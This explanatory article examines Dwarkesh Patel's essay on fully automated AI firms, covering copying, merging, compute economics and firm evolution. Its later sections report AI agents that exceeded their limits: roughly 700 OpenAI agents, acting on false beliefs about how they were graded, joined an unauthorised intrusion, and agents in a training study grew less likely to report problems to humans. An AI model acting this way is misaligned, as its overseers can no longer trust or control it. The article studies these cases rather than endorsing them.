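# Dwarkesh Patel's thought experiment on fully automated firms

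## The essay and the company it imagines

*What fully automated firms will look like* is an essay about a company in which every worker and manager is an AI. Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote it, hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, a long-form interview show on AI, science and history. He published the essay on the show's website and dates it 31 January 2025 in the site's index, *Essays*. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two AI researchers, helped him develop it. Patel calls such a company a fully automated firm or, more often, an AI firm, and asks how it would differ from the companies people run now.

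Patel argues that AI firms could grow, coordinate and improve in ways that human firms can't, even if no single AI were smarter than a very capable person. A trained AI is a file of numbers, so its owner can run as many copies as they can pay for, give each one a different job, and then try to combine what the copies have learned into a single model. None of this is possible with a good employee. Patel thinks even people who expect human-level AI soon overlook these collective advantages when they picture today's world with a very smart assistant, working alone, added for everyone.

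Patel had been trying the idea out on people for months. In August 2024 he interviewed Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI whom he later quoted in the essay on why companies don't evolve, and asked whether companies would automate from the chief executive down or from the workers up. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen expected them to start at the bottom, with AIs filling the lower ranks and a human with taste and long-range vision staying in charge to choose among their proposals. Branwen thought that firms like this should beat wholly AI ones, which would keep making short-sighted choices that were easy to justify. Patel's essay instead automates the chief executive, and does so most lavishly of all. He assumes this is possible rather than arguing the point against Branwen, since an AI that can do anything a person can do can presumably also supply the vision.

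Patel rehearsed most of the argument in December 2024 on *Human evolution and AI evolution*, a Clearer Thinking podcast episode with the interviewer Spencer Greenberg, who had already commented on a draft. Greenberg put a strong version of the claim to him: even if AI never exceeds the level of a very able human, a million copies that work together perfectly, and much faster than people do, would still upend the world. Patel said he basically agreed, but added a caution that he left out of the essay. People took thousands of years to learn how to run large organisations, and he expected that building a really efficient AI firm would take many years.

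His two collaborators, Erdil and Besiroglu, weren't describing companies of the near future either. They had been running Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and when they later appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast, they were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. The first chapter of that episode is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades".

### What Patel takes for granted

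The essay begins after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Patel means descendants of today's language models that can do basically anything a human can do. He leaves aside whether and when anyone will build such systems, and he warns readers that he isn't predicting what GPT-5, then OpenAI's forthcoming model, would do.

He also rules out emulations, which are computer simulations of particular people's brains. The economist Robin Hanson had already written about these in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy in which firms scan the brains of a few outstanding people and run many copies of each as workers. Patel discusses many of the same topics, but when he writes of an AI version of a famous engineer, he means a trained model with that engineer's level of skill, not a scan of the engineer's brain.

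Patel opens the essay by calling it idle talk and saying he is "25% sure this roughly describes how firms of AGIs will actually work". The estimate is conditional on AGI, so it doesn't measure how likely AGI is to arrive. Even if firms of AGIs do exist, Patel thinks his picture of them is probably wrong. The 25% applies to the picture as a whole, and a reader could reasonably be much surer of some parts than of others.

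Patel writes more confidently than 25% would suggest. He says that AIs which exchange their internal representations directly would have "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", and that an AI firm would preserve its copies' know-how perfectly. It seems fairest to read such sentences as descriptions of the imagined company, subject to the doubt he states once at the top.

### An imagined Google

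Patel's running example is Google, with about 200,000 employees, some 30,000 middle managers, hundreds of products and one human chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

Patel regards hiring and training talent as an extreme bottleneck for companies today, but an AI firm would need to go through it only once. In his example, Google would train AI equivalents of Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of its most celebrated engineers, and then run a million copies, each starting work with all the skill and judgement of the original. Because the cost of training would be spread across all the copies, Google could afford to give the original doctorate-level knowledge of every relevant field and close familiarity with every system the company depends on.

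Patel thinks management would change even more. The human Pichai reads filtered reports, looks at dashboards and attends important meetings, but most of what happens at Google never reaches him. An AI Sundar's attention would be limited only by the number of chips Google gave it. So Patel imagines replacing all 30,000 middle managers with copies of it, which would write the strategy for each product, review every proposed code change, answer customers and handle negotiations.

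At the centre is what Patel calls mega-Sundar, the AI chief executive that sends out the copies and absorbs what they learn. Suppose a customer writes in to complain that a Google product keeps losing her files. At the real company a support worker closes the ticket, and weeks later a tally of similar tickets may show up on somebody's dashboard. At the imagined one, a copy of Sundar reads the complaint. It already knows what the company wants from the product, and it can pass the fault straight to a copy of the AI Dean. What the two copies learn then goes back to mega-Sundar, together with the lessons of millions of other encounters, and mega-Sundar can revise the strategy for the product in light of all of them. (Patel doesn't use this case, but each link in the chain is his.)

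Mega-Sundar would simulate large decisions before making them. Patel imagines it considering whether to buy eBay to challenge Amazon. It simulates how the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, would respond and how the market would develop over three years. It then uses its last five minutes of data-centre time on 1,000 alternative strategies. Patel thinks it would be worthwhile for Google to spend $100 billion a year running this one executive.

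Patel sets out the argument under six headings:

- Copy: a firm can duplicate its best worker, or a whole team that works well together.
- Merge: the lessons that separate copies learn go back into one central model, and from there to everyone.
- Scale: a worker costs only the compute it uses, meaning the computing power that runs it, so the expensive jobs become those that repay a great deal of thinking.
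- Distillation: many copies would be specialists, which a firm makes by training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Patel expects them to differ in skills more than in general knowledge, because facts are so cheap to store.
- Evolve: a successful human company can't reproduce itself, whereas an AI firm could, and the versions that did well would spread.
- Takeover: a firm that can make any worker it needs has less reason to buy from other firms, so Patel asks whether one of them would end up as the whole economy. He doesn't think it inevitable.

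Some of these six could hold even if others fail. Copying follows almost directly from the assumption that AGI is software. Merging depends on techniques that Patel only sketches. Takeover depends on a theory of why firms are the size they are, which he draws from economics.

### The economics Patel borrows

The theory comes from the British economist Ronald Coase. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) described a puzzle he ran into as a student in London around 1930. His professor taught that prices do all the coordinating an economy needs, yet companies employed managers to coordinate. Lenin had said that Russia would run as one big factory, and many Western economists replied that this was impossible. But Coase pointed out that the West had factories too, some of them extremely large, and people planned inside them.

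In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) gave the example of a workman who moves to another department because someone tells him to, rather than because relative prices have changed. The example raises the question of why anyone gives orders if prices work so well.

Coase's answer was that using a market has costs, which economists now call transaction costs. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, draw up a contract, inspect what arrives and settle any disputes. A firm avoids many of these costs by replacing a long series of contracts with one, in which the employee accepts a wage and agrees to follow directions, within limits. This arrangement is most useful when the buyer can't say in advance what the work will be. A company that hires an engineer in January doesn't know what it will want her to fix in October, and negotiating a new contract for each repair would be tedious.

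But organising work inside a firm has costs too. As the firm grows, its managers become stretched and make more mistakes about where to put workers and equipment. Coase concluded that a firm tends to expand until handling one more transaction inside costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm. In Coase's terms, Patel's argument is that AI would lower a firm's internal costs.

One of those inside costs is the principal-agent problem, the loss that arises when someone acts on another person's behalf but has different aims or knows more than that person, as when a manager hides a failing project from the chief executive. Patel writes that a firm run by copies of one AI executive would have no such problem, because every copy would work only for the company's profit and have the judgement to see what matters. Copies of a capable executive could reasonably be expected to have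 that judgement, but the claim about their aims needs more support. Although copies of an AI may well share one another's aims, they will share the company's only if the original did, and Patel offers no argument that it would.

Patel makes one large exception in a footnote. Shareholders would still know about as little as they do today, which he puts at roughly nothing, while the AIs running the company would suddenly know everything. The principal-agent problem between owners and management would therefore get worse, even if the one between management and staff went away.

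The last borrowed idea is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but can't easily write down or teach, such as an experienced engineer's sense of which part of an old system will fail next. When the engineer leaves, the company loses that knowledge, and her successor may take years to acquire it. A copy of an AI would have this knowledge too, because whatever the AI has learned is in the numbers that make up the model, whether or not anyone can put it into words.

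Tacit knowledge also affects whether central control can work. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning isn't feasible because the knowledge it requires is scattered among people on the spot. In a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on transformative AI, Hitzig (2025) describes two ways powerful AI would weaken that argument. AI could codify local knowledge that used to be tacit, and it could increase the amount of information that anyone at the centre can take in and act on. Both changes would make central control more feasible and efficient. The framework is theoretical, so it supports Patel's intuition only to the extent that AI can capture what experienced people know.

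### First reactions

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, linked to the essay the day it came out. His post *The wisdom of Dwarkesh*, on the blog Marginal Revolution (2025), consists almost entirely of Patel's opening paragraphs. Cowen called the essay "important throughout" and joked that Patel might have been reading Garett Jones, an economist best known for arguing that a nation's average intelligence matters more to a person's prosperity than their own intelligence does. In May 2025 Patel released an animated version, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What will automated firms look like?*. Google sponsored it, and the animators made all of it with Veo 2, Google's video model.

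Many readers who commented on the Dwarkesh Podcast site were less impressed. A hardware engineer with thirty years of programming experience, who works at a company of 300,000 people, found the essay about as convincing as news that Jesus would return tomorrow. He could not believe that a computer would ever replace people in non-trivial jobs. His objection is to Patel's premise and doesn't address the reasoning Patel builds on it.

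Other readers granted the premise but still objected. One asked who would buy anything, since Google depends on advertising and its advertisers need customers with wages. Another worried that a mistake in one copy would spread to all of them almost immediately, whereas a slower human organisation might contain it. A third saw no reason why any human would remain in charge of such a firm, or of an economy full of them.

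The objection that bears most directly on Patel's argument concerned compute. One reader estimated that all the AI data centres in the United States at the time could run an effective workforce in the low to middle tens of millions, far too few for the world Patel describes. A firm with a fixed budget for a project would then have to choose between giving it all to one AI and splitting it between two, each of which could do only half as much thinking. Two might finish sooner, but they would use some of the budget to communicate with each other. Since AIs already work quickly and around the clock, the reader guessed that firms would usually care more about cost than speed and would lean towards the single AI. Another commenter expected coordination among AIs to use almost none of the budget and the number of AI workers to eventually reach the billions. Much of the disagreement is about timing,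 because a shortage of compute would limit the first AI firms more than later ones if computing power keeps growing.

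## Copying workers, teams and whole firms

Patel argues that an automated firm could spend money on computing power to run more copies of its best worker. A company with human staff that wants Jeff Dean can only offer him a higher salary, and if he accepts, his previous employer loses him. In the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel extends the idea to teams such as the early staff of SpaceX and the "Traitorous Eight", the engineers who left one semiconductor company in 1957 and founded another. An AI firm could copy a team like that to work on a thousand projects at once, and each copy would keep the members' ability to work together.

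### What one more copy costs

The cost of a copy has two parts:

cost per copy = training cost ÷ number of copies + running cost

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm spends an extra $1 billion teaching its AI engineer every system the company owns, and each copy then uses $20,000 of compute a year. If the firm runs 1,000 copies, the training adds $1 million to the cost of each, so a copy costs $1.02 million in its first year. If it runs a million copies, the training adds only $1,000, and a copy costs $21,000. A large AI firm could therefore afford training that a small one couldn't.

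But Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models, the most capable of their day, is growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. A firm that wanted to keep up would need 3.5 times as many copies each year to hold the training cost per copy steady.

Patel writes that once a firm has one engineer of Dean's level, the marginal copy "costs pennies". That is true of duplicating the file, but someone must also pay to run the copy. A programming test called MirrorCode, in which an AI has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, gives some idea of that cost. Clark reported in *Import AI* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished one task in 14 hours for $251, and that the test's designers thought a person would need between 2 and 17 weeks.

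That works out at about $18 an hour, or $157,000 for a copy that runs all year, which is comparable to a good human salary. The savings come from how much the copy gets done. An engineer on $100,000 a year would cost roughly $4,000 to $33,000 for the same job, so the AI was between 15 and 130 times cheaper. Rebuilding a program also suits AI unusually well, because it can check its work against the original. "Pennies" looks wrong as an hourly rate for a top worker, but Patel's broader point that the work would become very cheap holds up better.

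### Specialists that know the same facts

Patel expects firms to distil most copies into specialists rather than keep them identical. A copy running a data centre, for example, would understand every component in it. The calculation above then applies to each speciality separately. Training a specialist costs little per copy if 10,000 copies do the job, but may not be worth the money if only three do.

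Patel thinks these specialists would still share most of their factual knowledge. A plumbing AI doesn't need particle physics, but leaving it out would save almost no space. He says Llama-7B, a small language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), already contains more knowledge about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert has. If a human-level AI has over a trillion parameters, most known facts would take up less than 0.7% of it. He thinks complex skills and tacit knowledge need far more room, so he expects the copies to differ there. He compares the copies to the body's cells, which each carry the whole genome but use only a small part of it.

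The 0.7% is a rough guide. Some of Llama-7B's parameters hold its ability to write sentences, so the share for facts is smaller. But the model also gets many facts wrong, and fixing that would take more space. Either way, the space needed looks small compared with the convenience of having a plumber who can tell when a problem is electrical.

### How many copies the chips could run

The reader who thought compute would limit the AI workforce to tens of millions made two claims, one about the total size of that workforce and one about how a firm should divide its share.

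Splitting a fixed budget among copies of an AI can finish a project sooner, but it doesn't add any work. Suppose the budget buys 100 hours of an AI's time. One copy could work for 100 hours, or ten copies could work for ten hours each. The ten copies would finish much sooner, but the firm would still get only 100 hours of work, or 90 if each copy spent an hour keeping the others informed. Splitting the budget can still make sense when a deadline matters, or when ten independent attempts are more likely to find the answer than one long one. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is sceptical that large numbers of agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains.

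The commenter who expected coordination to take almost no effort didn't dispute the arithmetic. He argued that the copies would want the same things, because a developer controls what an AI learns from far more closely than any employer could control a person's upbringing. He acknowledged that this depends on alignment being fairly easy. He expected the total to be in the billions and linked to *Counting AGIs* (cash and Taylor, 2024), which divides all the compute available for running AGIs by the amount that one AGI needs. BlueDot's *Counting AGIs* sets out the same method.

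The numerator of that fraction is now much better known. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents could run on hardware built with the memory chips that manufacturers are expected to ship from 2025 through 2027. With today's most capable models, the hardware could run about 33 million to 170 million agents. Because agents can work around the clock, they would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

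So both commenters were roughly right, one for expensive models and the other for cheap ones. Patel's million AI engineers at Google would take up at most 3% of the hardware, even if they ran on expensive models. But these are counts of today's agents, and nobody knows how much compute a worker who can do anything a person can do would need. If such a worker needs ten times as much as the best current model, the top of the range drops to 17 million. The limit is also rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

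### Dearer chips and cheaper tasks

What a firm would pay for a chip depends on what it could earn with one. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped develop the essay, made a rough estimate in *AGI is still 30 years away*, a conversation with Patel. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, costs about $30,000 and does roughly as many calculations a second as the human brain, by some estimates. If it ran software as good as the brain's, its owner could use it to do a job that pays $50,000 to $100,000 a year and recover the price in four to seven months. Besiroglu rounded this to about a year and used it to estimate how long an automated economy could take to double, with each chip's earnings buying the next chip.

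The calculation leaves out electricity and buildings, and it assumes that wages don't fall and the chip's price stays at $30,000. That price would probably rise if the chip earned its buyer two or three times as much every year. Patel makes this point himself in a 2026 post, *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*. He argues that an H100 that could do a software engineer's job should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the market rate when he wrote.

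Patel doesn't expect supply to catch up soon. AI companies' compute grows about threefold a year, which he breaks down into better chips (1.4 times), new factories (1.2 times) and production capacity that used to serve phones and other devices (1.8 times). The third source has nearly run out. He points out that Google already pays SpaceX a reported $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, roughly twice the market rate.

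One objection is that ten million extra engineers would push down engineers' pay, and the rent on chips with it. Patel calls this the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken idea that there is a fixed amount of work to go round, and notes that economists don't generally expect skilled immigration to lower wages in the long run. But he admits that this shock might be too big and too fast for that pattern to hold. The rest of the economy has time to adjust in the long run, and copies could arrive much faster than immigrants do. Li and Bye see a possible glut. Their estimate implies that AI companies are building for $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion in annual revenue, while current growth would bring them about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

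If Patel is right about the chip shortage, copies would cost more than the pennies he suggested for as long as the shortage lasts. Running a copy on one of these chips would cost the firm whatever someone else would pay for the chip. At $250,000 a year, a penny would buy a little over one second of chip time.

All this seems to conflict with *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Roodman and Bye found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill had been falling 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctorate-level science, at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

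The two findings are about different prices. One is about the price of compute, and the other is about the cost of a task, which is the price of compute multiplied by the amount the task needs. In another invented example, a task takes ten hours on a chip that rents for $2 an hour, so it costs $20. A year later the rent has doubled to $4 an hour, but a better model finishes the task in one hour, so it costs $4. The better model can itself cause the rise in rent, because an hour on the chip now produces ten times as much and people will bid more for it.

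Something similar happened with computers in general. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Over the same period, computers took a growing share of national income.

For an AI firm, any fixed level of skill should keep getting cheaper, but the best worker available may not. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* describes a compute shortage driving up the price of the most capable models while small, cheap ones quickly reach the level those models have now. A firm that could manage with last year's AI engineer would do very well, but it might have to use this year's if all its rivals do.

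I would be wary, too, of applying the 13-fold figure to a payroll.

 

The price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level ages, from 66% a quarter when it is new to 32% a quarter two years later. The rate also varies a lot by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of a 24.5-fold fall a year on one maths benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another. Benchmark prices also leave out what a firm has to pay for failed attempts and for checking the results.

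### What stays scarce

When compute is scarce, an AI firm has to ration it among jobs. Patel would give an enormous share, $100 billion a year, to the AI chief executive he calls mega-Sundar. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so mega-Sundar's budget is two and a half times as large. At $250,000 per chip, it would rent 400,000 chips. Those chips could instead run 400,000 AI engineers, twice the number of people Google employs.

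Patel defends the expense by saying that one strategic insight could be worth billions and one overlooked risk could cost tens of billions. This is a good reason to spend a lot, but it doesn't justify spending $100 billion. The right amount depends on how much the last billion improves decisions, and he gives no reason to think the hundredth billion would improve them as much as the first. He seems to know this, since the only figure he insists on is "more than one".

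Intellectual property and private data would also be scarce. Since every firm could get excellent labour, a firm's advantage would have to come from something its rivals lacked. Patel writes in a footnote that General Motors can hire as many of Tesla's engineers as it likes. In his imagined world it could also run copies of equally good ones, but it still wouldn't have Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving data used to train it.

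General skill probably wouldn't give a firm an advantage for long. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best freely available models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Knowledge of the firm's own customers and machines should protect it for longer, but copying makes that knowledge easier to steal, a danger Patel doesn't discuss. Know-how once spread across thousands of employees would be stored in a file, and a thief who took the file would have the whole workforce.

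### Copying a whole company

Patel says the most profound difference between AI firms and human ones is AI firms' ability to evolve. The argument comes from Gwern Branwen, who asked in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* why the best companies don't clone themselves until every business descends from a single brilliant ancestor. Some companies are much more efficient than others, and the gaps last for years, so a company that could clone itself would have plenty to gain.

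Branwen answers that evolution needs variation, selection and replication. Companies vary, and the market selects among them by bankrupting some, but they can't replicate. When a large company spins off a division, the new firm may be nothing like its parent, because a particular group of people and their habits made the parent good. Even the original can't keep copying itself from one year to the next because, as Patel put it to Erdil and Besiroglu, the culture dilutes, or people leave, get old or die. Branwen thinks that, new technology aside, the average company is hardly more efficient than it was 50 years ago.

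He offers no measurements for that last claim, and he probably overstates the general one. Fast-food chains reproduce the same restaurant quite faithfully thousands of times, but they do it by writing down almost everything the staff need to know, which a firm can't do with tacit knowledge.

An AI firm could copy its models, their accumulated records and the arrangement of who does what, without having to write its know-how down. Suppose an AI firm that runs warehouses well in Ohio wants to open in Poland. On the first morning, the Polish managers would already know which schedules the Ohio managers had tried and abandoned, and why. The firm would still have to find warehouses, licences and customers in Poland, since it couldn't copy those. Patel's own example is Elon Musk. If investors think he's unusually good at building hardware companies, they could give 100 AI equivalents of him $100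 million each and assign each one to a different industry.

Faithful copying isn't enough for evolution, and it can get in the way. Branwen refers to the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average into two parts:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is how good a firm is, w is how many offspring it has, w̄ is the average number of offspring, and Δz is how much the offspring differ from their parent. The first term is positive when better firms have more offspring. The second is negative when good firms' offspring are worse than their parents.

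In an invented example, five firms have quality 10 and five have quality 6, so the average is 8. Each good firm founds three new ones and each poor firm founds one. If the new firms match their parents, the first term is 1, the second is zero, and the new firms average 9. If every new firm drifts back to 8, as Branwen thinks human companies tend to, the second term is −1 and cancels the gain. If the original ten were instead exact copies of one firm of quality 8 and copying stayed perfect, the second term would be zero. The first would also be zero because the firms don't differ in quality, so the average would stay at 8.

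An AI firm would therefore have to create variation on purpose, by giving its copies different training, teams or strategies. That costs money, since most changes to a successful firm will make it worse, and somebody has to fund the bad versions until they fail, which may take a long time. Branwen points out that a bankruptcy is a single piece of information about millions of decisions, so it takes many varied firms to learn which decisions mattered. An owner with $10 billion to invest might well prefer 100 copies of the proven firm to 100 experiments, and each owner who did so would leave less evidence about which decisions matter.

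Patel's biological analogy raises the same difficulty. He likens human firms to bacteria and AI firms to eukaryotes, the group of organisms with more complex cells that includes all animals and plants. He wrote that bacteria had "barely changed" in 3 billion years, then added a footnote saying that the biologist Niko McCarty had corrected him. He keeps the narrower point that evolution entered a new regime of complexity when one cell began living inside another.

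But bacteria, Branwen's example of the replication that companies lack, copy themselves very well and have still stayed simple. Patel gives two reasons for this in another footnote. Bacteria produce energy at their surface, which grows more slowly than their volume, and they compete by dividing quickly, which favours a short genome. If AI firms competed mainly on how fast and cheaply they could copy themselves, they might stay simple for much the same reason.

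## Merging knowledge and managing the copies

A copy begins with everything the original knew, but the two learn different things once they start work. One might deal with a customer in Lagos while the other handles a fault in a data centre. In a firm with a million copies, each would soon know something the others don't. Human companies share such knowledge through meetings, manuals and informal conversation. Patel thinks an AI firm could instead merge what its copies have learned into one central model, then send out new copies that know all of it.

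### The merging loop

Patel calls this central model mega-Sundar in the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. If one copy learned which suppliers bluff about deadlines, for example, the next negotiators would already know.

Patel compares this to Tesla, whose Full Self-Driving software can learn from the driving records of millions of drivers. When Patel interviewed his two collaborators in April 2025, he and Besiroglu returned to the example of Tesla, where the cars collect the data, headquarters works out the improvement, and every car gets the update. Besiroglu pointed out that people can't separate these steps, because whoever observes something also has to make sense of it. An AI firm could collect information anywhere and leave the thinking to a much larger model at the centre.

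But Tesla has an easier job than mega-Sundar. Its cars all do the same thing, and a bad steering decision usually shows up within seconds, whereas a copy that loses a contract may never find out why. Patel also thinks mega-Sundar could improve on what he calls the naive method of gradient updating and averaging. That method adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each batch of examples, so it usually takes many examples to teach anything, while a firm would want to learn from a single conversation with a regulator.

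Patel suggests that the copies could write summaries, share latent representations, or have particular insights written directly into mega-Sundar's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. He doesn't explain in detail how any of this would work.

Summaries are the simplest option because any model can read them, but they leave out what a copy knows and can't put into words. This tacit knowledge is much of what makes an experienced copy valuable.

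Latent representations, the numbers that encode what a model is processing before it produces any words, could carry more information than text. Patel expects models to exchange them much as the layers inside a single network already do, so he thinks miscommunication would almost disappear. Layers can use one another's numbers because they were trained together, and an exact copy of the model could use them too. But Patel expects most copies to be specialists, and a smaller specialist made by distillation has different internals. It would need some kind of translator, which could lose information.

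Editing the weights would make a lesson permanent. But a model doesn't store each fact in a separate place, so an edit that adds a fact about one supplier might make mega-Sundar slightly worse at something unrelated, and somebody would have to test for that.

Patel also compares mega-Sundar and its copies to speculative decoding, a technique for running language models faster. A small model guesses the next few words, and a large model checks the guesses and corrects any it rejects. This saves time because checking several words at once is quicker than producing them one by one. Mega-Sundar could supervise its copies in the same way, but only where checking a decision is quicker than making it, which seems plausible for a refund but doubtful for a product strategy.

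In a footnote, Patel wonders whether a firm would want perfect transmission. Forcing copies to communicate in discrete tokens (separate symbols, like words, but not necessarily from a human language) might be useful because the sender has to compress what it has seen into an insight. He notes that leaders already have to make people keep things simple.

The footnote looks more realistic than the main text given the volume of information involved. In 2026 OpenAI put about 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Xu Chao's Chinese-language report, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, the agents used about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, or roughly 148,000 tokens per agent per hour. At that rate a million copies would use 148 billion tokens an hour. Even if each copy sent back a summary a hundredth as long, mega-Sundar would have to read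 about 12,000 novels' worth of text every hour. It could share the reading among many copies of itself, but those copies would then have to merge what they had read.

Patel writes that every bit of the copies' tacit knowledge would be preserved and "given due consideration". A firm of this size would probably have to discard most of what its copies saw, and a lot would depend on how well it chose what to keep.

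### What the millionth copy learns

Merging what the copies learn is useful only if they can learn on the job. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that the models of the time mostly couldn't. He described a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point, because people are valuable in that nobody has to build a separate training process for each small task they do, such as reading slides prepared the way one particular lab prepares them.

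Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually, and to reach human level in perhaps five to ten years. His timeline has since shortened, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he says he expects superintelligence by 2030.

The December 2025 post also has a more modest version of mega-Sundar, which Patel credits to a conversation with the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents do jobs and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind" model, which distils it in batches. Each agent might combine a core of general reasoning ability with the knowledge its job requires.

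Patel expects diminishing returns from combining what more and more copies learn. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but the next 1,000 would learn less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He guesses that the benefit might follow a power law in the number of agents. If, for illustration, the total value of the lessons grew with the square root of that number, a firm with a million consultants would learn about 32 times as much as a firm with 1,000, despite having 1,000 times as many.

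This weakens the essay's claim that AI firms would innovate quickly because they'd have enormous populations. Patel drew on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's idea of societies as collective brains, but a million people in different trades and places run into more new things than a million copies doing the same job. An AI firm would get more out of merging if it did many kinds of work, or if it told some copies to try things the others hadn't.

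### One vision and many departments

Patel thinks a company the size of Google could be much more the product of a single mind. In the interview he imagined a "mega-Jensen", after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and pointed to SpaceX, Tesla and Nvidia as companies whose founders have kept their vision alive for an unusually long time. All three companies succeeded, but other founders have presumably imposed bad ideas just as thoroughly at companies few people remember.

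Erdil put more weight on motives. An employer can choose whom to hire but has little control over what those people want, whereas a developer can fine-tune an AI's preferences. He therefore thought the principal-agent problem might go away. Patel replied that incentives were the smaller problem, and that large organisations suffer mainly from limited bandwidth, because nobody at the top can take in or pass down enough information to keep everything coherent. Erdil agreed that bandwidth was the bigger problem, but added that a shared vision may matter so much in human companies partly because their incentives are bad.

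Conflicting incentives and limited bandwidth are hard to separate in practice. Suppose a product is running six months late and the chief executive doesn't know. The manager may have hidden the delay to protect a bonus, or reported it on page 40 of a document the chief executive had no time to read. More bandwidth helps in both cases, since it's harder to fool a boss who reads everything. But it can't help if the boss doesn't want what the owners want. Patel may well be right that bandwidth is the larger gain, but the claim that the principal-agent problem disappears depends on Erdil's argument about preferences.

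A firm with a single vision would still have to decide how to plan. Patel suggests that the board could decide everything centrally, spending $10 billion of compute to compare one-year plans with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores a decision by playing out many possible sequences of moves. Or the firm could let departments compete and give more capital and compute to those that do well. Patel says that today we would call such choices culture, and he expects markets to keep selecting the firms that choose well.

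Competition between departments is hard to reconcile with Patel's other claims. Departments run by the same mind with the same merged knowledge will tend to have the same ideas, so the firm will learn little from comparing them. Rewarding departments for results also gives each one a reason to make its results look good. A support department judged on closed tickets might close them too early. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that developers typically train today's agents on narrow goals such as the number of customers served. A firm that did this in each department could end up with much the same conflicts that firms have among human managers.

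### Whether the copies would want what the firm wants

Hadfield and Koh accept part of Erdil's argument. Most people dislike work, and developers can in principle build AIs that don't, so a firm might not need to monitor its AIs for shirking. But Hadfield and Koh doubt that anyone can yet choose an AI's preferences reliably. They compare this to writing an employment contract, which can't spell out what to do in every situation. A developer who specifies a reward leaves similar gaps, and can't look inside the trained model to see how it has filled them. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and the model also advised a user with marriage trouble to hire an assassin.

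Copies can also agree with one another and still not do what their owner wants. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on cybersecurity tests exchanged some 70,000 messages. The agents came to share false beliefs about how they were being graded, and about 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Xu, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown blames the model's values rather than the fact that many agents were working together. If he is right, better coordination between the agents would have made matters worse.

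Patel expects the principal-agent problem between shareholders and management to get worse, and there is now some evidence that bears on it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained what amounts to a very small AI firm. An AI chief executive hires up to eight specialists, all running on the same weights, and they coordinate through a message board and shared files. Training rewards all of them for the group's result, without estimating each one's contribution.

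The agents almost always refused to take harmful actions, and no agent joined a cyberattack in the tests. But as training went on, they became less likely to tell humans about the problem in two of the three scenarios that tested this. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training didn't reward reporting to outsiders, though their experiments don't isolate the cause. A firm that trained its copies only on profit wouldn't reward such reporting either. Shareholders could use their own AIs to check the company's records, but those AIs would need access and might be copies of the model they were checking.

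### The same mistake a million times

An auditor that shares a model with the company is likely to miss the same things the company does. Hadfield and Koh warn that when many agents are copies, their mistakes may not cancel out as different people's mistakes often do. They mention the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off markets in 15 minutes.

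A standard formula from statistics gives an idea of how much this matters. If a firm averages the judgements of N copies, and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ, the average is as reliable as that of this many independent judges:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, ten copies are equivalent to about 3.6 independent judges, a thousand to just under five, and a million to no more than five. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many of a team's agents add independent evidence. The method also indicates whether a team has hit a hard ceiling of this kind or would still gain from more agents.

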